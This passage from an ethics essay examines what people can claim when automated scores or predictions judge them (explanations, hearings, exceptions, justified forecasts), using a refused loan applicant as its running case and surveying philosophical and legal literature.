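- a hearing: the lender should consider what she has to say before its refusal becomes final;
- an exemption: the lender should not judge her by this inference at all.

### Speaking up for oneself

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh opens *The Right to Explanation* (2022) with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge. He can't follow rules that he doesn't know, or correct a mistake that he can't see. Vredenburgh calls what he lacks informed self-advocacy and divides it into three abilities:

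- representation, which means making one's interests known to decision-makers, including when they write the rules;
- agency, which means adapting one's behaviour to the rules to reach one's goals;
- accountability, which means getting decision-makers to correct mistakes and unfairness.

An interest can support a right only if it is weighty, widely shared and under threat. The right must also protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh thinks a right to explanation meets these conditions in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and in which some people hold power over others.

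The explanation has to include the rule and the reasons for it, because evidence alone is often useless to a layperson. Personality tests kept Kyle Behm out of service jobs, and he learned from a friend that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people would not have known what to do with the same evidence. Someone who lost a job offer over her credit score may not know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that this inference is doubtful.

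On this view, the lender owes the transferred employee an explanation of why it counts moves. If the reason is that people who can't pay their rent tend to move, she can answer that she moved because her employer transferred her.

The argument gives the employee a strong claim to reasons and a hearing, but a weaker one to a different result. Accountability mainly serves to catch misapplied rules, and the lender applied its rule correctly. The employee objects to the rule itself, and Vredenburgh accepts that people generally have no claim to an equal say in the rules of private companies, only to have their interests taken into account.

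### Exceptions to a rule

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) begins with people whom a generally accurate model gets wrong. Developers train and test models for average performance, which doesn't show that a model suits a particular person. Nobody can list the exceptions in advance, because a developer who could would fix the model. Human decision-makers have blind spots too, but these differ, so an applicant whom one employer overlooks may impress another. If every employer uses the same software, they may all overlook her.

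Cen and Raghavan conclude that a decision-maker may not presume that its model suits the person it is judging. Before it harms someone, it must take care to rule out that she is an exception, and more serious harms require more care. It must consider how much relevant information it has about her and how uncertain the prediction remains. More information would remove some of that uncertainty but not all of it, because her future isn't settled yet. In their extreme example, a model predicts that a newborn will one day commit murder. However much information the model had, the baby's future would still be too uncertain to justify locking it up for life.

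A decision-maker can violate this right even when the decision is correct. A judge who sentenced people by flipping a coin would wrong every defendant, including those whose sentences turned out to be right. A careful decision can also turn out badly without wronging anyone. People therefore have a claim to a justified conclusion rather than a correct one. This standard suits forecasts well, because an applicant who is refused a loan can never prove that she would have repaid it.

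To enforce the right, Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure in three stages, borrowed from American discrimination law:

1. The person shows that the decision-maker neglected the possible harm, the information about her or the uncertainty.
2. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed others disproportionately.
3. The person can still win by proposing a better procedure that avoids those costs.

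This procedure would help the transferred employee. She could propose that the lender add one question to its form, asking applicants why they moved.

It is harder to say how certain a lender must be. If it could refuse only people who were at least 90% likely to default, it would have to lend to everyone with more than a 10% chance of repaying, and it would soon go out of business. Cen and Raghavan do not provide a scale for measuring harm. In lending, the right they describe makes more sense as a duty to look for relevant facts than as a duty to be nearly sure.

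### Forecasts that fail on their own terms

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a broader attack in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024). They examine systems that use machine learning to predict what a person will do and then decide about her on that basis, such as criminal risk scores. Developers defend these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues studied eight of them and found that the same problems undermined those promises in each case:

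- an accurate prediction need not lead to a good decision;
- developers can rarely measure exactly what they care about;
- the people in the training data differ from the people the system will judge;
- nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning;
- technical adjustments can't fully repair unequal performance between groups;
- letting people contest decisions uses up the savings from automation;
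- people change their behaviour in response to the system.

They argue that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. Huang and Grote accept that developers must establish a model's general reliability, but they treat contestation as a separate process in which the person has to find the error in her own case.

Wang and colleagues treat the cost of appeals, which organisations often complain about, as a reason against using the forecast in the first place. If software is cheaper than a loan officer only because nobody can contest its decisions, the savings come at the expense of the people it misjudges.

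The critique is more convincing for prison sentences than for loans. Every lender has to predict repayment, so one that gave up statistical forecasts would have to rely on somebody's hunch. Repayment is also close to what the lender cares about, whereas an arrest is a poor measure of crime. But a prediction doesn't settle the decision in lending either. A lender that knows an applicant has a 0.35 chance of repaying the full amount still doesn't know whether the applicant could manage a smaller loan.

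### Can an inference wrong someone by itself?

The arguments so far concern what organisations do to people. Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, argue that people can also wrong us by what they believe about us, as when someone we love believes the worst of us. According to *How can beliefs wrong* (2020), believing that others are inferior because of their race or sex insults them, even if the believer never says so and respects all their rights.

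Basu, in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, describes a diner, Jim, who mistakes another guest for a waiter. Suppose Jim relied on the guest's skin colour, and most dark-skinned people in the room were staff. The statistics would then support his guess, but the guest could still feel wronged. Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, argues that a belief's being false or irrational can't explain every such wrong, because in an unjust world there may be good evidence for an objectionable belief. If she is right, an accurate inference from accurate records could still wrong the person it describes.

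*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the idea that a belief can wrong someone. On this view, someone who reasons badly ends up with an unjustified belief, which others may criticise, but typically owes nobody an apology for it. Jim wronged the guest by what he said to her. The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on whether a belief that is never voiced can still be an insult.

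Scores may not wrong people even if beliefs can. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) defends Basu and Schroeder's thesis for beliefs but not for credences, which are degrees of confidence. Forming a belief closes an inquiry, whereas adjusting one's confidence leaves it open. A 0.35 chance of repayment looks like a credence, while the label "introvert" looks more like a belief. There may also be no believer, since the software presumably has no beliefs and perhaps no employee thought about the applicant. But a lender that refuses everyone below 0.5 and won't look at further evidence has closed the inquiry in practice. The transferred employee can object to an inquiry being closed in this way without proving that anyone holds a belief about her.

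A related doctrine, moral encroachment, is easier to apply to models. It holds that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified, and Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, distinguishes it from wronging by belief. In one version, a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher. A lender could likewise require better evidence to refuse a loan when the applicant would lose her home than when she would go without a new television.

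### What if the forecast was reasonable?

People have no moral claim to a true forecast. A lender that did its best with the evidence it had does not wrong an applicant merely because its reasonable forecast turns out false. If lenders owed applicants true forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated lender would constantly wrong some of them without being able to tell which.

The reply doesn't defeat a person's claim to a justified forecast. The lender's forecast of 0.35 may be reasonable until her employer's letter arrives, but if the lender then ignores the letter, its forecast is no longer the best it can make.

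### A stricter standard for machines

Human decision-makers are often opaque too. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that nobody ever subjected bank managers or actuaries to the scrutiny that a right to explanation would require. Telling an applicant that her short loan history counted against her may not be enough. To judge whether that is fair, she would need to know whether a longer history indicates responsible borrowing or merely correlates with wealth. But Taylor thinks asking an automated system for such reasons makes as little sense as asking a cloud why it rained. Taylor would judge these systems by their outcomes. If automated lending consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object, however the model works.

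Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that explanations are usually superfluous, impossible or not the best way to get what people want from them. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of similar areas of science policy. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right to explanations.

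The charge of a double standard has good replies. Vredenburgh also applies the right she defends to human bureaucracies, and notes that British employers must already give dismissed employees reasons on request. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* adds that explanations produced after the fact for complex models may be inaccurate, so they protect people less than contesting a human decision can. Treating both kinds of decision alike would then leave people worse off when a machine decides.

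People can also ask the organisation for its reasons, since somebody at the lender chose to count moves. According to *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025), people see automated systems as "hand puppets" of the institutions behind them, and want to know why an outcome is right as well as how it came about. Taylor recognises that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but observes that companies usually keep those secret too. However, companies choose to keep them secret, and the law can limit that secrecy.

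Outcome figures wouldn't help the transferred employee unless somebody had recorded why people moved. Both papers also argue against a right to explanation, which she doesn't strictly need. She can submit her employer's letter without knowing anything about the model's weights, so she still has a claim to a hearing even if the critics are right about explanations.

### Can people use what they learn?

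Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo argued in 2025 that people need statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo propose that independent institutions instead establish that models are safe, as they do for medicines. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) finds that most explanation techniques are inaccessible to people without technical knowledge, and compares trust in a model to trust in a compass or in the engineer who built a bridge.

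The comparison with bridges is imperfect because a sound bridge carries everyone who crosses it, while a model that passes every test will still be wrong about some people. Independent testing is valuable, but it can't show whether the model was wrong about the transferred employee.

People may also need less technical information than the objection assumes. Vredenburgh cites the welfare debts that Australia calculated by averaging people's income. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistakes without knowing in detail how the software had handled their files. Where that isn't enough, she wants people to have free help from experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing. An adviser who sees many such notices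 can also spot patterns that no single applicant could.

### Is a score a protected opinion?

People are free to think badly of one another and, within limits, to say so. A company could argue that its score is an opinion and that nobody has a right to its good opinion. Some German courts have treated credit scores as value judgements, and in 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma held that free speech law protected Google's ranking of a website as an opinion. But in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the US Supreme Court gave reduced protection to a credit report that wrongly said a builder had filed for bankruptcy, partly because the report concerned a private matter and only five subscribers had received it.

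As a moral argument, the objection is strongest against forcing a company to change its opinion. It doesn't show that the company may act on that opinion without listening to anyone. An employer is free to believe privately that women make poor engineers, but that doesn't entitle him to reject them. Legal freedom to hold an opinion also doesn't make it harmless or fair. If Basu and Schroeder are right, a person can wrong someone by holding a belief that the law rightly permits.

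### Gaming, cost and confident complainers

If people know how a model works, some will try to fool it. Vredenburgh replies that decision-makers should tell people what causes the desired result. Universities that know a ranking counts recreational facilities may build gyms that do little for students' welfare, and telling them what improves it would give them a better target. This reply concerns people planning their next application. Someone contesting a past refusal can't change what happened, and the lender can phone her employer to check a letter she provides. The danger is greater with personality tests, because anyone who knows which answers employers like can give those answers.

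Cost matters more when the stakes are low. Vredenburgh's right doesn't apply to trivial decisions. Where a decision imposes serious harm or denies someone an entitlement, the right prohibits methods so opaque that people can't learn how to comply with the rules. Where an organisation hands out benefits, more general explanations may be enough, and software could provide them while human advisers concentrate on appeals. Cen and Raghavan likewise accept a cursory check when little harm is possible.

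Unfairness between applicants is a more serious worry. Confident, educated people are better at complaining, and the evidence on who appeals suggests that support makes a large difference. Free advisers would help, but requiring the lender to look for exceptions before refusing anyone would help more, because asking applicants why they moved would also reach those who never complain.

### One person at a time

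In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) warn that individual privacy rights have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. They describe a "transparency fallacy", in which information about an algorithm gives people the illusion of a remedy. They still want individual rights, but think impact assessments, judicial review and agencies acting on users' behalf deserve more attention. The Australian tribunal's rulings on averaged debts support their concern.

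This is a good reason not to rely on individual challenges alone, but it doesn't show that the person making a challenge has no claim. A patient injured by a surgeon is entitled to a remedy even if her case does nothing to improve the hospital. Better testing of models also leaves out people whose circumstances are too rare to show up in the figures, and they have the most to gain from a hearing.

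### Three inferences compared

The strength of these claims depends on the kind of inference. The table compares an age estimate that restricts someone's account, a forecast that they will default on a loan, and a rating of their suitability for a job. The last row concerns holding the inference, and the other rows concern acting on it.

| What she might claim | Age estimate | Default forecast | Suitability rating |
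|---|---|---|---|
| A true conclusion | Strong once she offers proof | None | Doubtful, since people can reasonably disagree |
| A justified conclusion | Modest if the restrictions are minor | Strong | Strong |
| A hearing | Seldom needed if the proof settles the matter | Strong | Strong, but of little use if nobody can say what the rating measures |
| An exemption from the inference | Weak | Weak, except for particular inputs | Strong if nobody has shown that the rating is relevant to the job |
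| That nobody holds the inference | Weak, unless it draws on intimate data | Weak against a lender, stronger against a company that sells it | Fairly strong if it labels her character |

An adult whom a website mistakes for a teenager needs a quick way to prove her age, not a chance to explain her personal circumstances. Once she has proved it, the company has no excuse for treating her as a child. Until then, it may reasonably act on a guess, because the alternative could be to demand documents from everybody. But the proof should not be more intrusive than the mistake. If she must submit a passport scan, which the company then stores, to lift a small restriction, she has a legitimate complaint about the remedy.

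Nobody yet knows whether the transferred employee will default, so she can't claim a right to a correct forecast, but she can claim that the lender should use good evidence and consider what she knows about herself. Cen and Raghavan connect this claim to a form of dignity that consists in recognising what is particular about each person, and they stress that it doesn't require a favourable decision. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) similarly ties rights to explanation in court to procedural justice, which concerns how people reach a decision. The lender wrongs the employee if it throws her letter away unread, but it may not wrong her if it reads the letter, asks sensible questions and still refuses.

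A loan applicant has little moral claim to object to a lender just having a forecast about her, since it can't lend responsibly without some view of the risk. A credit bureau is different because it holds scores to sell them. Anyone who wants to stop other lenders from acting on a badly founded score has to object to the bureau supplying it.

The suitability rating is the most troubling of the three. If software labels an applicant a poor team player, she can offer references, but she can't rebut the label properly until the employer explains what it means and why it matters for the job. If the employer can't explain it, a hearing would only let her argue against something undefined, and she has a good claim that the employer should not use the rating at all. She also has more reason to object to the existence of this rating than to that of a repayment forecast, because the rating judges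 her character and may follow her to other employers. An interviewer can form an equally unfair impression, but it usually stays with one employer, and she has a chance to change it during the interview.
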